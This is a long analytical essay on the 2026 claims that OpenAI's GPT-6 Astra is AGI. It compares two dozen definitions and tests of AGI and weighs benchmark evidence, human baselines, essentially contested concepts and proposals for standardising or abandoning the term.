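Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in March 2026, before Brockman did, that AGI had arrived. The podcaster Lex Fridman had defined AGI as an AI that could start a technology company and grow it until it was worth $1 billion, and asked Huang whether this might happen within five to twenty years. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports his reply: "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI."

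Huang then pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company must last. He imagined an AI making a simple app that a few billion people used for 50 cents before it disappeared. One lucky app like this would satisfy the definition, even if the AI that made it could do little else. Later in the conversation, Huang put the chance of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

### The September statements

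OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman told reporters that people might look back on this model as the arrival of AGI. He believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide. Fortune (2026) reports that he was thinking mainly of Astra's ability to operate a computer. He had once expected AGI to come in one big moment, but now said it had come in pieces.

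When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, the answer was that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to The New Stack's account, which Siegler quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Brockman was no more definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one might cross "most people's AGI threshold". That would settle the question by majority opinion, which Turing designed his game to avoid.

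The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) says Brockman was using OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". The article wrongly attributes this phrase to OpenAI's charter, which refers instead to economically valuable work. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age which humans the phrase refers to, what the systems must be smarter at, and with what tools and memory. OpenAI has not said, so nobody can check whether Astra qualifies.

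Unlike Brockman's remark about AGI, OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity had a written definition and practical consequences. A model at this level can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach it, and Axios reports that OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests and limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

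On 6 September Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", this time without defining the term. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, who had called the city "the birthplace of AGI". Huang had a lot to gain from people believing the claim. Nvidia had made the chips that trained Astra, had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and was about to supply 400,000 more processors.

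Brockman had an interest too, since OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that OpenAI needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. On the other side, Marcus has staked $2,000 and a good deal of his reputation on AI falling short. These interests are a reason to ask for evidence, but they don't make anyone's claim false. Huang's post didn't obviously help Nvidia's share price, which fell 2 per cent on the next day of trading, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

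Sam Altman has as much reason as Brockman to want people to believe in AGI, but he was much less enthusiastic. Shortly before the launch, he called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast and said that declaring it would have no significance. He also said that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close. He had made similar remarks before. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", and at about the same time he told Bloomberg that AGI had become "a very sloppy term", according to Kahn.

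### The case that AGI is here

The strongest argument that AGI exists came from academics, seven months before Astra. In February 2026, Nature published an essay by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. Erika Johnson summarizes it for the University of California. The argument is essentially a demand for equal treatment:

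1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. No individual knows everything, avoids all mistakes or can do every cognitive task, so general intelligence can't require any of these.
3. We judge other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
4. Judged in the same way, current language models show as much breadth and depth as many people do.

Chen and colleagues describe three tiers of evidence instead of a single test. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation. The second is expert work, such as winning an olympiad gold medal or solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which few people ever achieve. They conclude that the best models have already reached the first two tiers, and that demanding the third would confuse general intelligence with superintelligence.

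Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford had made a simpler version of the case in 2023. They thought language models could do enough things that nobody had directly trained them to do to count as AGI. Agüera y Arcas now calls language an "AGI-complete" task, according to Musser. Predicting the next word of any text takes a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a system that masters language gains much wider abilities. Language is more separate from other abilities in people, and someone who loses speech through brain damage may still be able to play chess or compose music.

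Astra strengthened the case that AGI had arrived. Its results on ARC Prize's unfamiliar games are hard to reconcile with the old complaint that language models only recombine what they have read, and so must fail at anything really new. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI that could finish the games would need many more moves than a person, but Astra needed fewer. It worked out the rules and tracked them in a compact notation it invented as it went along. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote small programs for each game, including a maze solver to which it added modules for combat and moving guards.

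Several philosophers replied to the Nature essay in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Daniel Story noticed that the essay starts by defining AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. It later calls requiring a body "anthropocentric bias", even though controlling a body is arguably one of those tasks. Chen and colleagues could fix this by excluding physical skills from their definition, as DeepMind does.

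Tim Maudlin objected to the third step. A machine that looked up its answers in an enormous table, which listed a good reply to every possible conversation, would talk as well as a person without being intelligent. He argues that behavior that is good evidence of intelligence in a person can be poor evidence in a machine, because we know the person has a human brain.

Astra isn't a look-up table, and a definition based on what a system can do doesn't depend on how the system does it. But Maudlin's point matters for predicting what a machine will do next. If a woman passes the bar exam, we can assume she can also read a clock and notice that a client is upset, because people who can do the first can nearly always do the others. We can't assume this about a machine until someone checks. Walsh told Information Age he was confident that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do that Astra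 can't.

Chen and colleagues have a weaker answer to the criticism that models need vast amounts of text while children learn from a few examples. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as good as one who took a year. That's true of chess, but if an employer changes its accounting software, a bookkeeper who needs ten years to learn it is not as good as one who needs a week. Joscha Bach, another of the AGI pioneers, tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than we have and would learn much better.

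*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, objects that the essay treats "general intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as interchangeable. The distinction is worth keeping because many readers take AGI to mean systems that can replace people at work, and language models may not be able to do that even if they are as flexible as individual people.

### Reliability, memory and supervision

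Marcus's first reply to Brockman, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), was fairly generous. He called the model a genuine advance and was pleased that it built explicit models of the games it played. For him, the key question was how robust that ability was, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also wanted to see Astra try the ten tasks from his bet with Brundage, and said that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. That last claim is probably too harsh, at least about the novel.

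Marcus criticized Huang more sharply, saying he had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) adds that Marcus thought such declarations confused the debate, and that Astra still fell short of conventional definitions of AGI despite its progress in areas such as programming.

Independent tests give some support to the doubts about reliability. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 61 on a general index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra fell in the rankings on a version of *GDPval*, the test of office work, and did worse than Sol at customer support and at reasoning over long documents. The firm also measures how often a model invents an answer when it doesn't know one. Astra did so 51 per cent of the time, which is much better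 than Sol's 92 per cent but still worryingly high for work such as accounting.

Live Science also reports complaints that OpenAI kept changing its published scores. An early draft of the announcement gave 98.6 per cent for ARC-AGI-3, and the final version gave 99.9. Two Stanford researchers suspected OpenAI of rerunning tests under slightly different conditions until it got the best result. The ARC-AGI-3 change has a fairly innocent explanation, because ARC Prize lists both figures, for different levels of reasoning effort. OpenAI picked the higher one, but the difference is small.

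Critics also say that Astra can't build on what it learns. Forrester, a research firm that thinks Astra is AGI, concedes that Astra's learning "dies with the run". Brockman told Stratechery that it is a minor detail whether memories are stored inside the model or in notes it writes for itself, and that notes had worked surprisingly well. He is right that the method shouldn't matter, but the launch scores don't show whether Astra's notes would make it better at a job after three months than on its first day.

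The evidence on supervision is thinner. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. This shows little about Astra, whose main improvement was in operating a computer. AutomationBench, which tests whether an AI can complete business tasks that involve several programs, provides better evidence. Astra scored 41.4 per cent, and a system that fails more than half of these tasks still needs someone to check its work.

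Halperin would look for signs of AGI in real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation). If investors expected AI to make the economy grow much faster, these rates should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of growth. They have risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centers, but Astra's launch barely moved them. Real rates are useful evidence of what investors expect, but weak evidence of whether Astra is AGI, because investors may think that AGI is here and will spread slowly.

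### Whether the critics moved the threshold

Forrester accuses the critics of moving the definition of AGI towards superintelligence whenever a model gets close to meeting it. Its main example is Marcus, who helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition but answered Huang by citing the harder tasks from his bet with Brundage.

Marcus can't have invented his ten tasks to keep Astra out, because he and Brundage published them in December 2024, almost a year before the Hendrycks definition and twenty months before Astra. ARC Prize also warned before Astra's release, in March, that a perfect score on its games wouldn't prove AGI. Forrester is right that Marcus chose the harder of his two standards, but Astra would have failed the easier one too, because it invents too many answers to get full marks for memory.

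Forrester also wrote its own criteria in advance, in August 2025. It expected AGI to arrive in four stages, and now says Astra has reached the first, "competent" AGI. Astra builds its own tools, learns within a session and can clarify a user's goals, though not reliably. But the first stage requires only that a system be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision, which is similar to what the pioneers of AGI meant by narrow AI.

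The companies have also moved the threshold, usually downwards. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that OpenAI's charter still defines AGI by economically valuable work, but that OpenAI left *GDPval*, its own test of such work, out of the launch materials. A high score wouldn't have proved that Astra met the charter's definition, but it would have been relevant evidence.

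### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September the AGI Society published the most systematic check of the claims. The society collected tests that researchers had proposed over the decades and compared them with the public evidence about one system, GPT-6 Astra, but didn't run any new tests. Its table lists each test, what it evaluates and what Astra has achieved.

The tests include Turing's game, Nilsson's employment test, a robot making coffee in an unfamiliar house, Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks, and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers can't explain from its design. The society also considered benchmarks for robots, driving and scientific discovery. It concluded that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI", and that nobody had directly tested Astra on several abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence.

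Astra's reported scores vary widely. It got 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which consists of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer. On Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of very hard academic questions, it got 57.2 per cent even with tools.

The society also warned against crediting one system with what another has done. OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem within days of the AGI claims, but a more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra only helped to formalize and check it. The same objection applies to Ethan Mollick's count of the Metaculus conditions, which pooled results from three models.

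The society's own table comes close to breaking the rule. Under Astra's results for both Turing's game and the Lovelace Test, it lists "Prior GPT evidence", meaning evidence from earlier models. The label is accurate, but it isn't safe to assume without checking that Astra can do what those models could. Newer models usually can, but Astra did worse than its predecessor on several of Artificial Analysis's tests.

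### Verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

The table below applies 24 definitions and tests to Astra. "No" means that Astra fails an essential condition or that there is no sign it could meet one. "Cannot be determined" means that nobody has run the test, or that the definition is too vague to apply.

Astra meets four of the definitions and fails eight, and the evidence doesn't settle the other twelve. The four it meets are ones that weaker models already met or that allow close supervision. Three of the eight failures depend on physical work, which many researchers would leave out. Some published definitions therefore support the claim that Astra is AGI, but none of these requires a system to do most of a skilled adult's work reliably and alone.

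| Definition or test | Is Astra AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gubrud: usable wherever industry or the military needs a human mind | No | Much of this work is physical |
| Goertzel and Pennachin: reasonable self-understanding and self-control | Cannot be determined | Nobody has said how much is reasonable |
| Turing's game, including Kurzweil and Kapor's version | Cannot be determined | Nobody has published a trial of Astra |
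| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: generality alone | Yes | They thought the models of 2023 were general enough |
| Chen and colleagues: as general as individual people | Yes | They thought earlier models already qualified |
| Legg: the cognitive tasks people can typically do | Cannot be determined | There is no agreed list of tasks or people |
| Morris and colleagues: Emerging AGI | Yes | They gave much weaker models this rating in 2023 |
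| Morris and colleagues: Competent AGI | Cannot be determined | They didn't supply the tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: 100 per cent in ten domains | No | Astra often invents answers, which costs points for memory |
| Burnell and colleagues: ten percentiles | Cannot be determined | There is no published profile of Astra and no pass mark |
| Legg and Hutter: universal intelligence | Cannot be determined | Nobody can calculate the score exactly |
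| ARC Prize: learns any human skill as efficiently as people do | Cannot be determined | The games cover only a small share of human skills |
| Nilsson: the employment test | No | The jobs include cleaning and roofing |
| OpenAI's charter and its 2019 contract with Microsoft | Cannot be determined | Nobody has settled what "most" work means or measured it |
| OpenAI: generally smarter than humans | Cannot be determined | OpenAI hasn't said which humans, or at what |
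| OpenAI and Microsoft: able to generate about $100 billion in profits | No | OpenAI doesn't expect to break even until 2030, according to Kahn |
| Nadella: 10 per cent growth in the world economy | No | Growth is far lower |
| Huang: could build a billion-dollar company; Suleyman: can make $1 million | Cannot be determined | Nobody has published a trial of either |
| Marcus's offer to Musk: three tasks out of five | Cannot be determined | Nobody has tested Astra on them, and the terms name no judge |
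| Marcus and Brundage: eight tasks out of ten | No | Astra would need to do at least one of the three prize-level tasks |
| Metaculus: weakly general AI | Cannot be determined | Nobody has reported giving Astra all four tests |
| Metaculus: general AI | No | There is no sign that Astra can make a robot assemble a model car |
| Forrester: competent AGI | Yes | Astra can work in one domain under close supervision |
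| Better than the smartest humans at every cognitive skill | No | Goertzel told Musser that Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster |

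## Why researchers disagree about the test, and whether they could agree

For twelve of the 24 definitions in the table above, nobody can yet say whether GPT-6 Astra meets them. Someone only needs to run a trial to settle some of these, including Turing's game, Metaculus' easier question and the money-making tests that Huang and Suleyman favor. For most of the others, someone must first decide what the terms mean, because no experiment on Astra can show which people OpenAI means by "smarter than humans" or how much self-understanding counts as reasonable.

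Researchers should be able to settle disagreements about what a system can do by testing it, but testing can't settle what AGI ought to require. It only shows how much the choice of requirements affects whether a system counts as AGI.

### Which people

The choice of human baseline can matter a great deal. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts by members of the public at the 25 public games. At least two people beat each game, but players finished the whole game in only 145 of the attempts, or 42 per cent.

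Suppose a system finishes 15 of the 25 games:

| Human baseline | Games out of 25 | Does the system match it? |
|---|---|---|
| Games that every tester finished | 1 | Yes |
| Games that at least half the testers finished | 10 | Yes |
| Games that an average tester would finish | About 11 | Yes |
| Games that at least two testers finished | 25 | No |

The system does better than a typical person and worse than people collectively. The last row doesn't describe any individual, since different people may have beaten different games. The average also depends partly on the testing conditions. Testers had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each game they beat, so anyone who got stuck had a reason to give up and try another.

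The baseline for efficiency matters just as much. Suppose four people finish a level in 20, 25, 40 and 60 actions, and a system takes 40. Under ARC Prize's original rule, the baseline was the second-best player's 25 actions, so the system would score 39 per cent. The current rule uses what ARC Prize calls the "upper median", here the third player's 40 actions, so the same performance would score 100 per cent. ARC Prize had a good reason to change the rule, since on at least one level an unlucky early choice could put the best score out of reach.

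Expert baselines can be stricter than they look. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with experienced researchers at designing experiments and interpreting the results. The researchers each spent 4 to 16 paid hours studying the relevant field before they began. At least two attempted each task, and the baseline is the best attempt. If a system faces two experts and all three are equally good, each is equally likely to do best, so the system will beat the baseline only a third of the time.

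At the other extreme, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, want to compare AI with everyone alive. They give each question a difficulty level:

L = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of the world's population who would answer correctly, and B is the base of the scale. If B is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. Nobody has tested the whole world, so Romero and colleagues start with published results from school exams and other tests. A language model then estimates how everyone else would do, taking into account age, schooling, language and how much people forget after they leave school.

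They checked the method by predicting the results of whole samples from those of smaller groups, and the best versions made only small errors. However, the check did not include people who never took the tests, for whom the estimates matter most.

The right baseline depends on the question. Todd prefers skilled workers because employers don't hire people at random, which makes sense for judging whether AI can replace staff. But that baseline would be unfair to Chen and colleagues, who claim only that language models are as general as individual people, because no individual is skilled at everything.

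One of Todd's readers thinks any human standard is arbitrary, because an expert with a pencil is much better at mathematics than one without, and better still with software. Testers can give both sides the same tools, but this is harder now that professionals use AI themselves. *TasteVal* let its experts use Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to write code, but not to design experiments. If it had allowed both, each system would have had to beat a researcher working with another AI.

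### What the system has to do

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) find it mysterious that Morris and colleagues excluded physical tasks from their definition, since checking whether a robot has made coffee is at least as easy as checking whether a legal brief is persuasive. The exclusion makes more sense once we know what the definition is for. Someone forecasting unemployment has to count physical work such as roofing and cleaning, but someone worried about AI taking over AI research can ignore it.

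People also mean several things when they say that AGI must be autonomous. They may mean that it can work for a week without supervision, turn a vague request into a plan, or choose for itself what to work on. *Defining AI Agents* treats working without guidance and forming objectives as separate abilities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. Goertzel and Pennachin wanted something much closer to a person. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, quotes their description of a program that controls itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings".

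Testers can measure how long a system works without help and how well it plans. It is harder to test whether it could set its own goals, because companies train their models to do what customers ask. A model that never chooses a project may lack the ability or may be following that training. Many people would also prefer that nobody build a system that sets its own goals, which is a good reason to leave this ability out of a definition that companies are competing to meet.

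A reliability standard must put numbers on how well a system has to do each task and how often it may fall short. Small failure rates add up quickly. If a system enters each item in a company's accounts correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it has only a 37 per cent chance of entering 1,000 items without a mistake (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Testers can measure the failure rate, but how much failure to allow depends on the consequences. A shop owner might be happy with one wrong entry a month, but nobody would accept that error rate from software that sets insulin doses.

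The remaining choice is whether to give a system credit for a test it saw in training. Testers can often find out how much this helped by writing new questions of the same difficulty and checking how far the score falls, but that doesn't settle whether the help should count against the system. A learner driver who has practiced on the examiner's usual route still gets a license because we expect the skill to carry over to other roads, whereas with AI, testers have to check whether it does.

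In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposes keeping the task secret. A judge invents a job that a remote worker could do, such as answering calls for a company, and trains the candidate for it over several days. The candidate then does the job on an ordinary computer and gets feedback along the way. An AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

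Ng's test is hard to prepare for and measures learning as well as skill. But two judges may set jobs of very different difficulty, and one success at a call center shows little about whether a system could learn bookkeeping. Judges would have to repeat the test with many jobs, and somebody would have to decide how many are enough.

### A word that praises

Even if researchers ran all these tests and accepted the results, some philosophers would still expect them to disagree about AGI. In 1956 W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", such as democracy and art. Competent speakers never stop disagreeing about how to apply them, because people use these words to praise as well as to describe. Calling a country a democracy partly expresses approval of it, so people want the word to fit the kind of government they value.

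Aguilera Briones finds several of Gallie's features in "intelligence". The word expresses approval, covers many different abilities and changes as new cases appear, and people use it knowing that others use it differently. "AGI" has been used to rank people as well as machines, as Joanna Bryson complained to Scientific American.

Aguilera Briones leaves open whether the concept meets all of Gallie's conditions, including that the rivals recognize a shared example. The rivals probably do share one, since nearly everyone agrees that people have general intelligence. They disagree about what makes it general: how much people know, how fast they learn or how many jobs they can do.

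*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) suggests a more hopeful explanation, that rival definitions may answer different questions using the same word. Whether a system thinks the way people do is a separate question from whether it thinks as well as they do. If Chollet's definition is about how efficiently a system learns and the one in OpenAI's charter is about how much work it can do, Chollet and OpenAI can both be right about the same system.

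Romero and colleagues add that scientists often agree on units by convention. James Watt's horsepower let buyers compare very different sources of power without first settling what power really was. Researchers could likewise agree on one measure of learning speed and another of working ability, each with its own name.

These are good replies about measurement, but researchers would probably still argue over which measure deserves to be called AGI, because that name attracts money and headlines. Gallie's argument predicts this dispute well, but it doesn't rule out agreement on something more precise.

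### The values in a definition

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart make a related political argument. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning that it includes a judgment about which behavior is desirable, so every definition of AGI depends on somebody's view of what is worth doing. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI by work that people pay for, which treats other work as less important. A definition that leaves out physical tasks ranks mental work above manual work.

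Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that even definitions that start out neutral don't stay that way. Morris and colleagues say they want a common language for comparing systems, like the levels of automation engineers use for cars. But they also want to include tasks that are hard to measure, because people value more than money. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to presenting such values as technical decisions, not to the values themselves, and they want more people to have a say.

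The best reply is that people with different values often use the same measurements. Doctors in America and Europe measure blood pressure in the same units, although American guidelines call it high at a lower reading. Health is also a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. But disagreement about where to draw the line doesn't make the measurements useless, because a doctor can apply either guideline to the same reading.

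Testers could publish full results and let readers apply their own thresholds for AGI. This would make any chosen definition easier to challenge. A union that thinks care work should count, for example, could point to the results for care work instead of arguing about the nature of intelligence. Publishing full results wouldn't produce a single definition, though, and involving more people might make one harder to reach.

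### A theorem about generality

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, offers a mathematical argument that no system is general in itself. It can only be general relative to four things that somebody has to specify:

- a family of tasks
- a distribution, which says how much weight each task gets
- a way of scoring performance
- a budget of computing power, memory, practice, time and tools

Majumdar then lists nine conditions for AGI, all relative to these choices. Breadth, for example, requires a system to reach a set standard on all but a small share of the tasks. Other conditions require it to learn during a task, benefit from earlier tasks and accurately judge how likely it is to succeed.

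The main theorem is that, with the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, the same system can be AGI under one distribution over the tasks and not under another. The proof requires only that the system does better at some tasks than at others. One distribution consists entirely of a task the system does well, and the other consists entirely of a task it does badly. If the pass mark is set between the two scores, the system passes under the first distribution and fails under the second.

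This is correct for breadth, but it is a strange example of generality, because each distribution contains only one task. The proof also doesn't establish conditions such as benefiting from earlier tasks, which don't follow from a high score. Majumdar could probably construct an example that meets all nine conditions, but the theorem still wouldn't show whether reasonable lists of tasks lead to different verdicts.

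A second theorem concerns small changes to the distribution. If the definition lets a system fail 5 per cent of the time, a system that fails 1 per cent of the time qualifies. But if 6 per cent of the weight shifts to a task it can't do, its success rate falls from 99 to about 93 per cent (0.94 × 0.99), and it no longer qualifies.

Majumdar says that "arbitrarily small" changes can have this effect, but the theorem requires a change larger than the permitted failure rate. If a system never failed under the original distribution, moving 4 per cent of that distribution's weight could not push it over a 5 per cent limit on failures. A definition that allows some failures is therefore less fragile than Majumdar suggests.

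Requiring success under every possible distribution of tasks wouldn't help. Majumdar shows that a system's lowest possible average is its score on its worst task, since a distribution can put all the weight there. People would fail such a test too, because everyone does very badly at something. Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence also depends on a choice of distribution, because it weights environments by program length.

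Majumdar concludes that a claim about AGI is undefined unless it specifies all these choices. But many useful properties are relative. A train passenger can be moving quickly relative to the track and not at all relative to the seat, and speed is still meaningful as long as we know what we are measuring it against. For AGI, an obvious candidate is the work that people actually do. The theorem shows that a verdict can depend on the list of tasks, so researchers have to write the list down, but it doesn't show that they can't agree on one.

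Majumdar also argues that no computer program could always tell from a system's code whether the system is AGI. But testers don't need such a program, because they can get good evidence about one system at a time by giving it work to do.

### Whether the vagueness matters

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared reaching AGI to driving to the Bay Area. The region around San Francisco has no exact boundary, but someone setting out from Chicago doesn't need one. The boundary matters only when the travelers get close and discover that one meant Oakland and another meant San Jose.

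This is a good defense of how people used the term for its first twenty years. When AI could sort mail or filter spam but not do both, "AGI" referred clearly enough to something much broader. Toner makes the same point by calling AGI a "fuzzy cloud", useful from a distance, but thinks AI is now inside the cloud. Systems might have met all the definitions at about the same time if their abilities had improved evenly, but progress has been uneven, so years may pass between meeting the first definition and meeting the last. Astra already meets four of the definitions above and clearly fails eight.

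Irving's comparison also suggests that people need an exact boundary when they have to settle a bet or decide when a contract ends. A researcher trying to give models better memories can work without one.

### Dropping the term

Other researchers want the field to pursue goals other than AGI. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Christopher Graziul and colleagues argue that AGI makes it harder to set good goals, because people who use the same word assume they want the same thing. Developers who promise a tool for everything can also put off deciding what it is for, a habit the paper calls "generality debt". Engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it, which is difficult if those conditions could be anything.

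Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues would replace the goal of AGI with many specific goals, chosen with more help from users, other disciplines and the people AI affects. They would then use well-established methods to measure whether a system meets the needs of particular people, such as patients.

They admit they can't rule out that a better definition would solve these problems. But they think people like AGI because it gives the field one big goal, which conflicts with having many goals. They also doubt that careful wording can overcome the excitement that "general" and "intelligence" create. In September 2026, neither Brockman nor Huang used any of the several careful definitions available, which supports this doubt.

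Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating AGI as an event. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they contrast it with the atomic bomb, whose builders could see at once that it worked. They think that every kind of definition has a serious flaw:

- Definitions based on effects can't be checked until AI has spread through the economy.
- Definitions based on humanlike thinking depend on processes that are hard to observe.
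- Definitions based on tests encourage companies to train for the tests.

They would instead track how organizations use AI, one field at a time. In 2025 they noted that an AI agent could already compare products for a shopper, but that nobody had released a useful one for booking travel, where mistakes are expensive. They would watch separately for AI that rapidly improves itself, since AGI and rapid self-improvement could each occur without the other.

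Tracking use is a good way to learn how AI is changing work, but learning what a new system could do if someone stole it requires tests of specific dangerous abilities.

Toner would keep the idea of a turning point but specify which one is meant, such as AI that does all AI research or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Todd's list includes AI that can do most economically important remote work at no more than the cost of a skilled person. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who disputed a claim that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was already AGI, also asks for clearer milestones.

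Such milestones are better than "AGI" because they specify what to look for and suggest why it matters. But some of the old problems remain. "Most" remote work is as hard to count as "most economically valuable work", and another of Toner's milestones, AI "as adaptable as humans", again leaves open which humans.

The public wouldn't lose much if the term "AGI" disappeared. Todd reports that only about 10 per cent of people know what it stands for, and only about 70 per cent of attendees at the biggest AI conference do. Losing the idea of breadth would matter more. Todd argues that AI is a tool until it can do almost everything a person can, when it becomes more like an extra worker. Separate products might pass milestones in programming, law and accounting without any of them being able to replace an employee whose job keeps changing.

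*Defining AI Agents* suggests a way to keep that idea without a single yes-or-no answer. Researchers also disagree about what "agent" means, so the paper splits the concept into five dimensions, including autonomy, learning and consistency over time, and collects ways to measure each. "AGI" could remain the name for a similar set of measurements, including breadth. Anyone who needed a yes or no would still have to choose a threshold and say who set it.

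## What a community-vetted definition would need

Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which scores AI systems out of 100, has 33 authors from universities, companies and research institutes in North America, Europe and Asia. That is far more support than most definitions of AGI have, but co-authors are self-selected. A researcher who thought memory deserved more points could decline to join but could not vote against the paper. The project's website describes no procedure for objecting to the definition or revising it. Aguilera Briones adds that the authors also do the scoring, with no outside check or appeal.

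AGI has an official definition from ISO and IEC, international organizations that publish agreed rules and terms for many industries. Their *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines AGI as a type of AI system that "addresses a broad range of tasks with a satisfactory level of performance". A note adds that people often use the term in a stronger sense, for systems that can do every task a human can.

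A joint ISO and IEC committee on AI prepared the text. Under their general rules, a draft standard needs support from two thirds of the committee's full member countries that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. Researchers have a say only through their national standards body. Standards Australia (2023) later adopted the text unchanged.

AI researchers seldom use this definition, probably because it doesn't specify how broad the range of tasks must be or who has to be satisfied. A company could have claimed that ChatGPT met it in 2022, and a skeptic could deny that GPT-6 Astra meets it now, without either misreading it. The standard is meant to help customers, companies and regulators understand one another, which doesn't require a test.

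Some of its other terms differ from researchers' usage. Under its definition, an autonomous system must be able to change its own goal or intended use without outside control. The "highly autonomous" AGI in OpenAI's charter would then have to be able to change its own goals, which is presumably not what OpenAI meant.

Many surveys have asked researchers when AGI will arrive, but none from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked them to agree on a definition. Surveys usually supply their own, and the answers depend heavily on it. In a survey that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Jobs consist of tasks, so the two events ought to happen at about the same time, yet the forecasts were 69 years apart.

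### Scoring the definitions themselves

Aguilera Briones has proposed a method, called DAF-AGI, for judging whether a definition could serve as a public standard. It rates definitions instead of AI systems. The user first identifies what a definition counts as an achievement, such as a finished task, a job taken over or a new skill learned. The user then rates the definition high, partial or low on five criteria:

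1. **Testability:** whether independent testers could follow the same procedure and get the same result.
2. **Breadth:** whether it requires a wide range of abilities, fixed before anyone sees how a system performs, or success in situations the system wasn't prepared for.
3. **Autonomy:** whether it states if a system must act on its own. A clear yes and a clear no both rate high, and silence rates low.
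4. **Comparison:** whether it says precisely whom or what a system has to match.
5. **Stability:** whether the rules stay the same, or change only in a recorded way that keeps old results meaningful.

The last step is an audit of who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal against it, and who may revise the rules. The audit has no score, and Aguilera Briones doesn't add up the five ratings either. If a company wrote an excellent test of its own product, a single total would hide either the test's quality or the company's conflict of interest.

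| Definition | Testability | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforming people on many cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| DeepMind's levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's definition, with the ARC tests | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
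| Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' refusal to set a single definition | Low | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |

None of the definitions rates high for stability. ARC Prize replaced its first test with a harder one openly and for good reasons, but scores on the two tests can't be compared directly. The change to ARC-AGI-3's human baseline soon after launch is a more recent example of the same problem.

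Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring. Aguilera Briones assembled the definition in the first row from common arguments, so its low ratings don't count against any particular proposal.

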